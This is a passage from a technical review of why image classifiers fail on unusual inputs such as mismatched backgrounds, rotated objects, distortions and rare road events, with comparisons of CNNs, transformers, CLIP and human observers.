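Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much vision models rely on backgrounds by swapping them. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, cut out the objects, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. In one test set, the new background came from a picture of the same class, so a fish might be pasted onto the water from another fish picture. In the other, it came from a picture of a random class. Both sets contain pasting artefacts, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects the mismatch between object and background.

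A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 82.3% of images correctly with matching backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones, a gap of 6 percentage points. The gap was 14.3 points for a ResNet-50 trained only on the nine broad classes. Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after ImageNet training and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason the gap was smaller after ImageNet training but couldn't find one.

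In one study, for 87.5% of the objects, a search through the available backgrounds found at least one that made the model misclassify the object as the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, and the chance of an error with a randomly chosen background is much lower.

Backgrounds can also help models classify pictures correctly. Networks trained on pictures with the objects removed got 40% to 50% of answers right, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained in the usual way needed the background to get the right answer on about 35% of ordinary test pictures, so a model that ignored backgrounds would lose some accuracy on such pictures.

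Xiao and colleagues confirmed this by training a network on objects with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the unmodified pictures when both were tested on random backgrounds, and 22.3 points more accurate when the backgrounds always came from pictures of a different class of object. It was less accurate on the original pictures, and did little better than chance on pictures that contained only a background.

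In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied how badly the background fits the object. They pasted objects into 1,137 scenes from which the original object had been erased, then ranked each pairing by how similarly ten trained classifiers treat the inserted object's class and the scene's original class. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairings to the least similar. All 35 models showed the decline, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. With some backgrounds, though, more often human environments than natural ones, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew.

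Bersch and colleagues also examined where recognition failed inside one vision transformer. In some errors, many individual image patches pointed to the correct object, but the final answer was wrong. Re-ranking the answers using the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, but only on the pictures used to develop the method. Most of the accuracy lost to mismatched backgrounds came from other errors, in which few patches pointed to the correct object.

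Backgrounds can mislead vision-language models even more when the task is to name an action. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP on videos that showed a person doing one activity against the background of another. CLIP named the person's action in 4.3% of cases and the background's action in 15.1%. When the background came from a weather forecast, it answered "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time. CLIP received only one frame per video, so it couldn't use movement, which often distinguishes one action from another.

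### High confidence far from the training data

Reliance on the wrong cue explains why a model mislabels an image, but not why it often does so with high confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a theorem about this confidence in networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

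Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take any input x, a list of pixel values, and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions have flat sides and there are only finitely many of them, so beyond some point αx stays in the same region for good. From then on, the score of class k is

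$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where v_k and a_k are fixed numbers for that class and region. The constants a_k soon stop mattering, and the gap between the highest score and each of the others grows in proportion to α. Since softmax depends only on these gaps, the confidence approaches 100%.

Suppose three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the top class has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. Multiplying the scores by five gives 10, 5 and 0, which raises the top probability to 0.99 even though the order of the classes and the evidence are unchanged.

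The theorem has several conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear, as described above. Convolutions, ReLU and the usual ways of pooling values all qualify. Self-attention does not, because the weights it gives to patches depend on the picture, so the theorem doesn't cover vision transformers.
- No two classes may have identical v_k in the region where the input ends up. Hein and colleagues consider this almost certain for a normally trained network.
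- The result holds for almost every starting input x, with exceptions so rare that a randomly chosen x has zero probability of being one.
- The input must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs.

In experiments, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise pictures by increasing factors until a network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the median factor was 8.1. When they cut the pixel values back to the allowed range, 99.9% of the pictures still received more than 95% confidence. But multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88% of its values to the maximum, so these pictures look nothing like camera images.

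Their results on real photographs are more relevant. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on ordinary test pictures. Its average confidence was still 80% on photographs of house numbers and 74% on photographs of classrooms, although it had no correct label for either. The theorem is consistent with these figures but doesn't predict them.

Hein and colleagues proved that some kinds of network lose confidence far from their training examples. If a network's scores depend on distance to those examples and fade to zero far away, its probabilities become nearly equal there. With three classes, each would get about one third. They also trained ordinary networks to give low confidence on noise pictures, including noise altered to raise the networks' confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26% with no loss of accuracy on ordinary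 pictures, but on classrooms it stayed at about 74%. Training on noise therefore didn't solve the problem for unfamiliar photographs that resemble the training pictures more closely.

### Too few examples

Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare, dangerous situations have too little influence on training. A network learns in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. The training algorithm works out how each example would change the network's numbers, then averages these changes to get a gradient estimate. If an overturned truck appeared in one training picture in a million and each batch had 256 pictures, only about one step in 3,900 would include an overturned truck, on average.

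The theorem in Liu and Feng's paper compares two ways of estimating the gradient. One averages over all the examples in a batch. The other counts only the rare events and treats everything else as zero. If the ordinary examples cancel out on average, both methods aim at the same value. But within any one batch the ordinary examples don't cancel exactly, and what remains is noise. Under a further assumption, that rare and ordinary examples call for changes of similar size, the variances are related by

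$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all examples}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{rare examples only})$$

where p is the probability of a rare event. For one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger. Averaging over everything would take at least a million times as many examples to get an equally steady estimate.

These assumptions are strong for a vision model. An untrained detector learns a great deal from ordinary pictures of cars, so the contributions of those pictures would cancel only late in training. Liu and Feng consider the second assumption most plausible at the start of training. They write that neither assumption has to hold exactly, but they don't test the theorem on a perception system. Their paper is stronger evidence that rare events are hard to learn from than it is for any estimate of how much harder they are.

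Rebalancing the training data can help, for example by showing the model rare classes more often. According to Liu and Feng, existing rebalancing methods can handle common classes up to about a thousand times as frequent as rare ones, but in safety-critical driving the ratio often exceeds a million. The problem also gets worse as vehicles become safer, because they record fewer dangerous events to learn from.

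The pose experiments by Alcorn and colleagues support the general point that missing examples cause errors, since training a model on objects in random poses helped it with those objects but very little with others.

### Which explanations compete, and which combine

Texture and local shape are competing explanations for the same results. A network that calls the cat with elephant skin an elephant might be responding to the wrinkles or to short pieces of outline that came with the skin. A lack of training examples in unusual poses fits the pose failures better than background or texture does. Alcorn and colleagues used a plain grey background, which could remove helpful scenery but couldn't suggest a wrong label, and a bus on its side still has the same paint and windows.

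Scarcity and shortcuts reinforce each other. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training pictures of cows show grass and ten show a beach. A model that relies on grass correctly labels 99% of the cows and gets only the ten beach pictures wrong. Relying on grass would be just as accurate with a thousand times as many pictures in the same proportions. This supports the view of Geirhos and colleagues that larger datasets don't remove shortcuts by themselves. Overconfidence is a separate problem, since a model could call the cow on the beach a seal with either 40% or 99% confidence.

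Most of these explanations have support from experiments that changed one thing and measured the effect. Swapping an image's background shows that the background itself affects a model's answer. Retraining models on repainted pictures, random backgrounds, noise or new poses shows that training data affects their preference for texture, reliance on backgrounds, confidence and pose errors.

It is less certain that a stronger preference for shape makes models more robust. Repainting ImageNet changed the pictures in many ways at once, and Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this can improve robustness independently of shape bias. Comparisons between existing models can't settle the question because they show only correlations. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), the only consistent pattern was that models with more shape bias were less accurate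 on ordinary pictures. The best model on ImageNet-A, the set of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong, had a shape bias of just 17%.

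## Do transformers or larger training sets reduce these errors?

Most of the errors described so far came from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Engineers have since moved towards vision transformers and much larger training sets, with hundreds of millions of images from the web. Newer models make fewer errors on unusual images, but the two changes came at about the same time, so only controlled experiments can show which of them helped.

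### Early comparisons

In 2021, two research groups reported that transformers handled unusual images much better than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) that the comparisons were unfair. A typical one compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters (adjustable numbers), with a transformer that had 86 million. The models had also been trained on different image collections, for different lengths of time, and with different augmentation (changes to the training images, such as blending two together). Any of these differences could have produced the transformers' better results.

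Bai and colleagues trained two models of similar size, ResNet-50 and a small transformer called DeiT-S, only on ImageNet, for 100 passes each. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50 scored 76.9% and DeiT-S 76.8%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong, ResNet-50 scored 3.2% and DeiT-S 12.2%. Giving ResNet-50 the transformer's full training recipe raised its score only to 4.5%, and the best recipe the researchers found for it reached 6.3%. The transformer also did better on digitally corrupted pictures and on pictures with their usual texture painted over.

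Part of the gap on ImageNet-A comes from its filter, which used ResNet-50 itself. The gap was much smaller in the paper's comparison of DeiT-S with the larger ResNet-101 after 300 passes through the training data. The two models were about equally accurate on ordinary pictures, and ResNet-101 scored 17.6% on ImageNet-A, compared with 19.2% for the transformer. The transformer had half as many parameters, so its design did have some advantage.

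Bai and colleagues credited self-attention itself for the transformers' lead, but a year later two of them helped to show that convolutional networks without it could do as well as transformers on OOD images, or better. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) made three changes to convolutional networks: they cut the picture into patches at the input, enlarged the filters, and removed some of the steps between layers that rescale the numbers or apply a nonlinear function to them. At least part of the transformers' lead could therefore have come from design choices that came with attention.

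### CNS-Bench

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on artificial pictures that they could make gradually stranger. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes. For each class, they trained small add-ons that each push the picture towards one change, such as heavy snow or a cartoon style, at an adjustable strength. The add-on stays off during the first quarter of generation, when the layout takes shape, so the object mostly keeps its outline while its appearance changes. A filter then discards pictures that no longer show the object. The benchmark has eight styles and six kinds of bad weather or dust, each at five strengths.

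The main score is a model's drop in accuracy as the changes get stronger, divided by the drop for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The supplement also gives each model's total error relative to AlexNet's. Lower is better for both. The five models below were all trained on ImageNet and are broadly similar in size.

| Model | Type | Accuracy lost | Errors made |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | State-space model | 0.574 | 0.371 |
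| DeiT3 | Transformer, modern training recipe | 0.610 | 0.396 |
| ConvNeXt | Modern convolutional network | 0.686 | 0.359 |
| ResNet-152 | Older convolutional network | 0.790 | 0.498 |
| ViT | Transformer, basic training recipe | 0.926 | 0.569 |

A state-space model processes the patches of an image one after another, updating a running summary at each patch. VMamba does this along four paths across the image, so each patch can use information from patches in every direction.

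Dünkel and colleagues rank the models by how much accuracy they lose. VMamba loses the least, followed by DeiT3, a modern transformer, and then ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, which still beats the basic transformer. ConvNeXt loses more accuracy than DeiT3 because it starts higher. It falls from 93% on unchanged pictures to 79% at the strongest setting, while DeiT3 falls from 91% to the same 79%. If the models are ranked by total errors instead, ConvNeXt is slightly ahead. A driving system has to get as many objects right as possible, and the top three are nearly equal at that.

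The training recipe made a bigger difference. DeiT3 has essentially the same architecture as the basic ViT but lost about a third less accuracy. Pre-training the same transformer on ImageNet pictures without their labels lowered the score from 0.926 to 0.636, while pre-training it with labels on a much larger version of ImageNet lowered it only to 0.722. So a transformer trained with a poor recipe can do worse than an old convolutional network, and if a study compares only one model of each type, the difference it finds may come mostly from the recipes.

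The ranking also depended on the kind and strength of the change. The basic ViT did better than the other models with a light painting style but worse with a heavy one. Another limitation for driving is that the benchmark deliberately keeps the object's shape and position nearly fixed, so it tests a bus in a sandstorm but not a bus on its side.

### Attention, scanning and built-in rotation

Three papers from 2026 look more closely at which part of a design helps. Shabtay and colleagues replaced the transformers in a CLIP-style model with state-space models and tested both on five variants of the ImageNet test. The best state-space model averaged 35.2%, and the best transformer averaged 33.2%. The lead shrinks to about half a percentage point without ImageNet-O, a set designed to test confidence on unknown objects rather than accuracy. The transformer was ahead on ImageNet-A.

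The state-space version in this comparison also had a different text model. When VMamba and the best transformer used the same transformer-based text model, VMamba was slightly less accurate on a broad set of ordinary classification tests (26.1% against 27.3%). When both used a state-space text model, VMamba was 1.5 points more accurate, so the image model alone doesn't explain the result.

A small experiment in the same paper suggests that VMamba depends more than the transformer on patches being in their usual order, which helps when the layout is normal but hurts when it isn't. Shabtay and colleagues trained tiny versions of both models on small photographs and then shuffled the patches. VMamba's accuracy fell from 69% to 46%, and the transformer's fell from 68% to 60%.

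Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, asked whether a transformer's robustness lies in its attention maps, the weights that set how much each patch draws on every other. Ponnock trained small transformers to copy the maps of a trained "teacher" while learning everything else from scratch. The copied maps were almost perfect, on average 97 times closer to the teacher's than the maps of models that started from the teacher's weights and continued training. Even so, the copying models at first kept less of their accuracy on shifted pictures than the models that started from the teacher's weights.

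The difference depended largely on when training stopped. Ponnock's rule ended a run once accuracy on ordinary pictures levelled off, while robustness was still improving. When the runs continued to the end of their schedule, the gap in two of three cases fell below the threshold set in advance, although the attention maps hardly changed. Forcing the maps to become more varied had no detectable effect. The models were small and trained on 100 classes. All of them had attention, so the experiment doesn't test whether attention helps. It does show that a good-looking attention map is weak evidence of robustness, and that stopping training early can change the result of a comparison.

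Engineers can also build knowledge about the world into a network. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, redesigned ConvNeXt so that turning a picture by 90 degrees only rearranges the network's internal numbers in a known way. An ordinary network has to learn separately what a wheel looks like at each angle. When both networks were trained from scratch on nine collections of pictures, the redesigned one was on average 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the original. Its advantage shrank by about 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in training pictures, and the line fitted to this trend reaches zero at about 267,000 pictures. When both networks had first trained on ImageNet, the redesigned one was 2.8 points less accurate.

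Most of these figures are accuracies on ordinary test pictures, and the paper doesn't report a test on overturned objects. The redesign also did better in three tests on shifted pictures, with networks trained from scratch, by 1.5 to 15.3 points. In general, built-in structure helps most when data is scarce, and enough data can replace it. Even a huge collection has few pictures of rare objects, so better designs could still help there.

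### Accuracy on the line

Models that do better on ordinary pictures usually do better on shifted ones too. On a graph of accuracy on a shifted test against accuracy on ordinary pictures, models trained on similar data tend to fall close to a straight line. Miller, Taori and colleagues called this pattern "accuracy on the line" in 2021.

Suppose three networks trained on ImageNet score 60%, 70% and 80% on ordinary photographs, and 20%, 30% and 40% on sketches of the same objects. The line through these invented points predicts that a network's accuracy on sketches is 40 points below its ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond this prediction:

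$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{accuracy on shifted images} - \text{accuracy predicted by the line}$$

A new model that scores 70% on photographs and 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of 15 points, since the line predicts 30% on sketches. Another model that scores 85% on photographs and the same 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of zero, since the line predicts 45% for a model with its accuracy on photographs.

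Some papers define effective robustness differently. Ponnock, for example, divides shifted accuracy by ordinary accuracy. By that measure, the networks in the example that scored 60% and 80% on photographs have values of 0.33 and 0.50, although both lie exactly on the line. Ponnock points out the difference in definition. With longer training, the ratio rose, while effective robustness in the usual sense fell.

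Dünkel and colleagues used the line to check whether larger models are more robust. Larger versions of DeiT3 generally lost less accuracy on the researchers' benchmark, but having more parameters brought no further benefit after accounting for accuracy on ordinary pictures. The larger models made fewer errors on the changed pictures because they were better classifiers in general. The slope of the line also varied widely with the kind and strength of the change, so a gain on ordinary pictures doesn't produce a fixed gain on unusual ones.

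### Why CLIP seemed to break the pattern

CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 63.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. A network trained only on ImageNet would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right, even if it were more accurate than CLIP on photographs. Many researchers took CLIP's much higher score on sketches as a sign that it generalised in a way that earlier models did not.

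But the web is full of sketches, so they may not have been unfamiliar to CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, a public web collection used to train an open version of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches with closer matches in its training data, from 35% for those with the least similar matches to as much as 69% for those with duplicates. This is only a correlation, since a sketch with no close match may also be a strange or poor drawing.

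To test the cause, the researchers removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again. They started with about 200 million web pictures plus ImageNet, and made a separate version of this collection for each test set. For every test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, comparing images by a CLIP model's numerical descriptions of them. They then deleted every web picture that was more similar to the test picture than the ImageNet one was, so the remaining web pictures were no closer to the test set than ImageNet was.

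| Test set | Web pictures removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other depictions) | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0 | 43.7 |

Accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 points but stayed about 31 points above the line. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches.

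The last two rows matter more for driving because both sets contain photographs of real objects in difficult views or settings. The web pictures were about as similar to these photographs as ImageNet's were, so few had to be removed, and accuracy, which was already low, hardly changed. This CLIP model had trained on 150 times as many pictures as an ordinary ImageNet network but still got more than three quarters of ImageNet-A wrong.

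A larger training set improves results on a given test mainly if the added pictures resemble those in the test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP did about as well when trained on only the 100 million web pictures most similar to six test sets as when trained on all 200 million. Removing the pictures most similar to the test sets hurt its performance much more than removing the same number at random.

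### Better generalisation, or fewer unfamiliar pictures?

In the 2023 experiment, if the test picture was a sketch of a dog, the researchers removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data but left in sketches of cats, chairs and cars. CLIP could still learn what sketches look like in general, so Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove the whole style (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024).

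Researchers labelled 19,000 random pictures from a web collection of about 200 million, along with pictures from the usual test sets, as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous. They used these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest of the collection. By a strict count, at least 7.9% of the collection, or about 16 million pictures, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The 2023 version of the collection, which left out the closest matches to all the test sets, was still at least 6.4% renditions, or about 12 million pictures.

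The researchers then trained CLIP only on 57 million pictures that the classifier was confident were natural. It did noticeably worse on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that much of CLIP's success on these tests came from training on the same kinds of picture, and that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new ones. At the 98% precision they aimed for, about a million of the pictures could still be something other than natural images, so a perfectly clean collection might have lowered the scores further.

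The two experiments are compatible. A model that has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of many other things can recognise a sketch of a dog, even if it has seen few sketches like that one. This is real generalisation, because the combination is new. A model that has seen hardly any sketches does much worse. The word "illusion" fairly describes the claim that web-trained models handle entirely new kinds of image, but it goes too far if it means they can recognise only what they have already seen. Both experiments concern drawings and other renditions, which are easy to separate from photographs. Nobody has a comparable way to remove every "strange viewpoint" from a web collection, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted in 2023 that the pictures in ImageNet-A don't form a clear group. Other researchers have changed the test images instead of the training data, building LAION-C from distortions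 meant to be rare even on the web.

### Objects that the web lacks too

This dispute makes little practical difference for many unusual things on the road. The web has plenty of photographs of overturned lorries, horse-drawn carriages and flooded streets. A model trained on them may recognise these things because it generalises well or because they are no longer unfamiliar, and it makes fewer errors either way. But the photographs need to resemble what a vehicle's camera records. A press photograph of a crash in daylight may not help a model much in recognising a dark shape 150 metres ahead at night.

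The two explanations lead to different predictions for objects that have no similar pictures on the web. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on a small collection meets 100 unusual objects and misreads 50. After web training, 90 of the objects are familiar, and the model misreads 5% of those, or 4.5 on average. If web training has only made fewer things unfamiliar, the model still misreads half of the other ten, for a total of 9.5 errors. If it has also made the model better at generalising, the error rate on those ten might fall to 20%, for a total of 6.5. In the first case, the error rate on unfamiliar objects hasn't improved, and those ten objects now cause more than half of the errors. Testing the model on pictures that are easy to find online would miss this lack of improvement.

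The evidence from renditions suggests that the answer depends on what the training data lacks. If images from the web include a kind of vehicle, and also include other vehicles lying on their side, a model has some chance of recognizing that kind of vehicle on its side. If they include nothing that looks similar, the 2024 result gives less reason to expect the model to recognize it.

None of these experiments tests an object that is new in every respect, such as a one-off machine on a trailer. The sketch and photograph tests all use common objects whose names appear in web captions, so the tests measure covariate shift. More web data makes novel-class inputs rarer, but a CLIP-style model still can't classify an object correctly when none of the captions it is given fits.

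## How well do people do on the same images?

A low score on strange pictures can mean the model is weak or the pictures are hard. Researchers can only tell which by showing the same pictures to people, and most of the tests described so far didn't include human participants.

### Distorted photographs

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, in 85,120 trials. Some sets turned photographs into sketches or silhouettes, or gave them the style of a painting. Most of the others applied a change such as blur, noise or low contrast at several strengths.

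People sat in a dark room and saw each picture for 0.2 seconds, followed by a patch of noise called a mask. They then chose one of 16 categories, such as chair or dog. Most networks process a picture in a single pass from the first layer to the last, but the brain also sends signals back from later stages to earlier ones. The brief exposure and the mask limit this feedback, which makes the comparison with single-pass networks more even but also keeps people from doing their best.

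The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, although standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet were not. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures was more accurate than people on average across all 17 sets. Training on more pictures made a bigger difference than changing the network's design. In nearly all the sets, though, objects appeared in their usual poses. One set rotated whole photographs by quarter turns, but this doesn't show objects from new viewpoints, such as a bus from underneath.

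### Objects in unusual poses

The earlier pose tests had not included people. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues tested 24 people in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024). They rendered 147 pictures from 3D models of 51 objects, such as an airliner, a cannon and a canoe, without any background. The object was upright in 51 pictures and rotated in 96. For each picture, the viewer chose between two names, so guessing would score 50%.

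Half of the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. A mask followed each picture. They then repeated the test with no time limit and took 2.0 seconds per picture on average. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
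| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. The five networks, which included convolutional networks and transformers, lost more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on the rotated objects. The best of them, SWAG, was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures but got only 70.1% of the rotated objects right.

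The networks' score of 67.1% overstates how many objects they recognised, because it includes lucky guesses. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise an object, they recognised only about 34% of the rotated objects, compared with about 98% for people with unlimited time. This estimate is rough because the researchers had picked wrong names that a network was likely to choose, so the guesses may not have been random.

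The vision-language models varied widely. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored below people by about one picture in 96, while Claude 3 Opus, at 45.8%, did worse than guessing. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that such models, like people, can reconsider a picture using the two names they are given. But Gemini may also have been trained on more pictures of rotated objects, or even on the 3D models used in the test, which were available online.

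People who saw rotated objects for 150 milliseconds scored almost 19 points higher than those who saw them for 40, under otherwise identical conditions. Scores rose further with unlimited time, but that gain is harder to interpret because people were seeing the pictures for a second time and had both names on the screen from the start. The researchers consider any benefit from the earlier viewing negligible.

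Their selection of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage. They used another network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, to choose 51 rotated pictures that it recognised and 45 that it didn't, and they also took the wrong names from its guesses. Such choices can reverse a comparison. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment that cropped or blurred pictures until most people no longer recognised them. The last small change lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points and the machines' by only 14. When the crops were instead based on a machine's failures, the machine's accuracy fell by a fairly large amount and people's by a small amount.

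The pose test exaggerated the gap between people and networks because it included a larger share of EfficientNet's failures than random poses would. But the networks also did worse on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had recognised, where people with unlimited time were nearly perfect and the five networks averaged 80.0%. On the pictures it had failed to recognise, the networks averaged 54.2%. EfficientNet fails on only about 14.5% of random poses, so weighting the two averages accordingly gives the networks roughly 76% on random poses.

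The other main limitation is that the pictures have no backgrounds, and real surroundings can help or mislead a viewer. Ollikka and colleagues left backgrounds out so that only rotation could explain a difference in results between the upright and rotated pictures.

### Distortions that are rare even on the web

Because blur and noise are common in web pictures, *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with six new artificial distortions, each at five strengths. The study tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen students also judged 600 pictures each. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, had another 2 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, and could earn a bonus for high accuracy.

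The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column takes the highest score on each distortion from the models that the paper lists individually.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace each tile | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched: parts of the picture and its colours slide sideways | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines: short line segments replace the picture | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
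| Luminance checkerboard: squares become lighter or darker | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes: circles, stars and squares cover the picture | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers: patches of other pictures cover the picture | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

Across all six distortions, the best single model, a large transformer called EVA-G, scored 67.5%. The average person scored 47.0%, and the best human scores averaged 55.2%. Each participant apparently saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2% figure combines results from different people. GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%) scored between the average and the best human results. Older networks did far worse than people; ResNet-50 scored 19.9%.

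The best models matched people on the first three distortions in the table and did far better on the other three. The stickers and shapes cover 62% to 93% of the object, depending on their number. Li and colleagues think that some models identify the hidden object from the background that remains visible, which may explain part of the lead but would not help with an object in unusual surroundings.

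### Why the two studies seem to disagree

People did much better than the models in Ollikka's study of rotated objects, while the best models match or beat people on LAION-C. The results differ partly because the 67.1% in Ollikka's study is an average over five networks, whereas the LAION-C result is for the best of 58 models. The two studies are much closer when only the best models are compared, because Gemini 1.5 Flash almost matched people on rotated objects.

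The kind of change also matters. GPT-4o was 14 points behind people with unlimited time on rotated objects but 7 points ahead of the average person on LAION-C. Rotating an object in depth changes its outline and can hide the parts that identify it, while LAION-C's stickers, shapes and changes in brightness leave the object in its original pose.

Viewing time helps explain why the pose study's results differ from those of the 2021 study, in which people saw each image for only 0.2 seconds. It doesn't explain the difference from LAION-C, in which people saw each image for 2.5 seconds, longer than participants in the pose study usually took to answer.

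The pose study therefore suggests that many networks misname rotated objects that people almost always recognise within a couple of seconds, though it also shows that not every model does. LAION-C suggests that the strongest models can name objects despite strange visual clutter at least as well as people. Its percentages don't estimate how often models or people fail in practice, because Li and colleagues varied the strength of the clutter to make the task range from easy to nearly impossible.

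### Do people and models get the same pictures wrong?

Two viewers with equal accuracy may fail on quite different pictures. Simply counting how often they agree can hide this. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, two viewers who are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of pictures, even if they never make an error on the same one. Error consistency corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. It uses Cohen's kappa:

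$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two viewers' accuracies, and p_obs is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong. A kappa of 1 means they fail on the same pictures, and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two observers are each right on 70 of 100 pictures, and they are either both right or both wrong on 80. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to both be right on 49 and both be wrong on 9, so the expected agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52. Each observer makes 30 errors, 20 of them on pictures that the other also gets wrong.

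Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa for two equally accurate observers as the share of pictures on which one copies the other's result, if they answer independently on the rest. A kappa of 0.52 would correspond to copying on 52% of the pictures. The maximum possible kappa is lower when the observers' accuracies differ. For a person who is right 90% of the time and a model that is right 60% of the time, kappa can't exceed 0.29, even if the model also fails on every picture that the person gets wrong.

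In the 2021 study, models mostly failed on the same pictures as each other, even when they were trained in very different ways, while people failed on different pictures. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the data with confidence intervals and still found the gap between people and models, but many differences between models were too small to be statistically reliable. Even with 400 pictures, the uncertainty in kappa, the measure of this overlap in errors, spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the difference between people and models in the 2021 study.

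The pose study offers a fairer comparison than most, because people given 40 milliseconds to view rotated objects identified them about as accurately as the five networks did. But the networks' errors matched each other's much more closely than they matched people's. All the networks called a stretcher a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it. The networks also correctly identified some views of a jellyfish that most people couldn't tell from a lampshade in 40 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that networks rely on details and people on overall structure, though these examples are too few to establish this.

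On LAION-C, kappa between people and models was also low. Li and colleagues give its range as 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another. They conclude that newer models have become more accurate without becoming more like people, but the low values are weak evidence for this because kappa can't be high when accuracies are far apart. On the checkerboard pictures, for example, EVA-G was right 97.2% of the time and the average person 53.1%, so kappa can't exceed about 0.06. Only one person judged each picture, so the data can't be used to measure how well people agreed with each other.

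### Measuring difficulty by human accuracy

Averages over many distortions also mix easy pictures with hopeless ones. Xu and colleagues reanalysed 14 of the 17 sets from 2021 and placed each distortion, at each strength, on a scale of human difficulty. They first convert people's accuracy a into a logit, l = ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The score is then

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{d} - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

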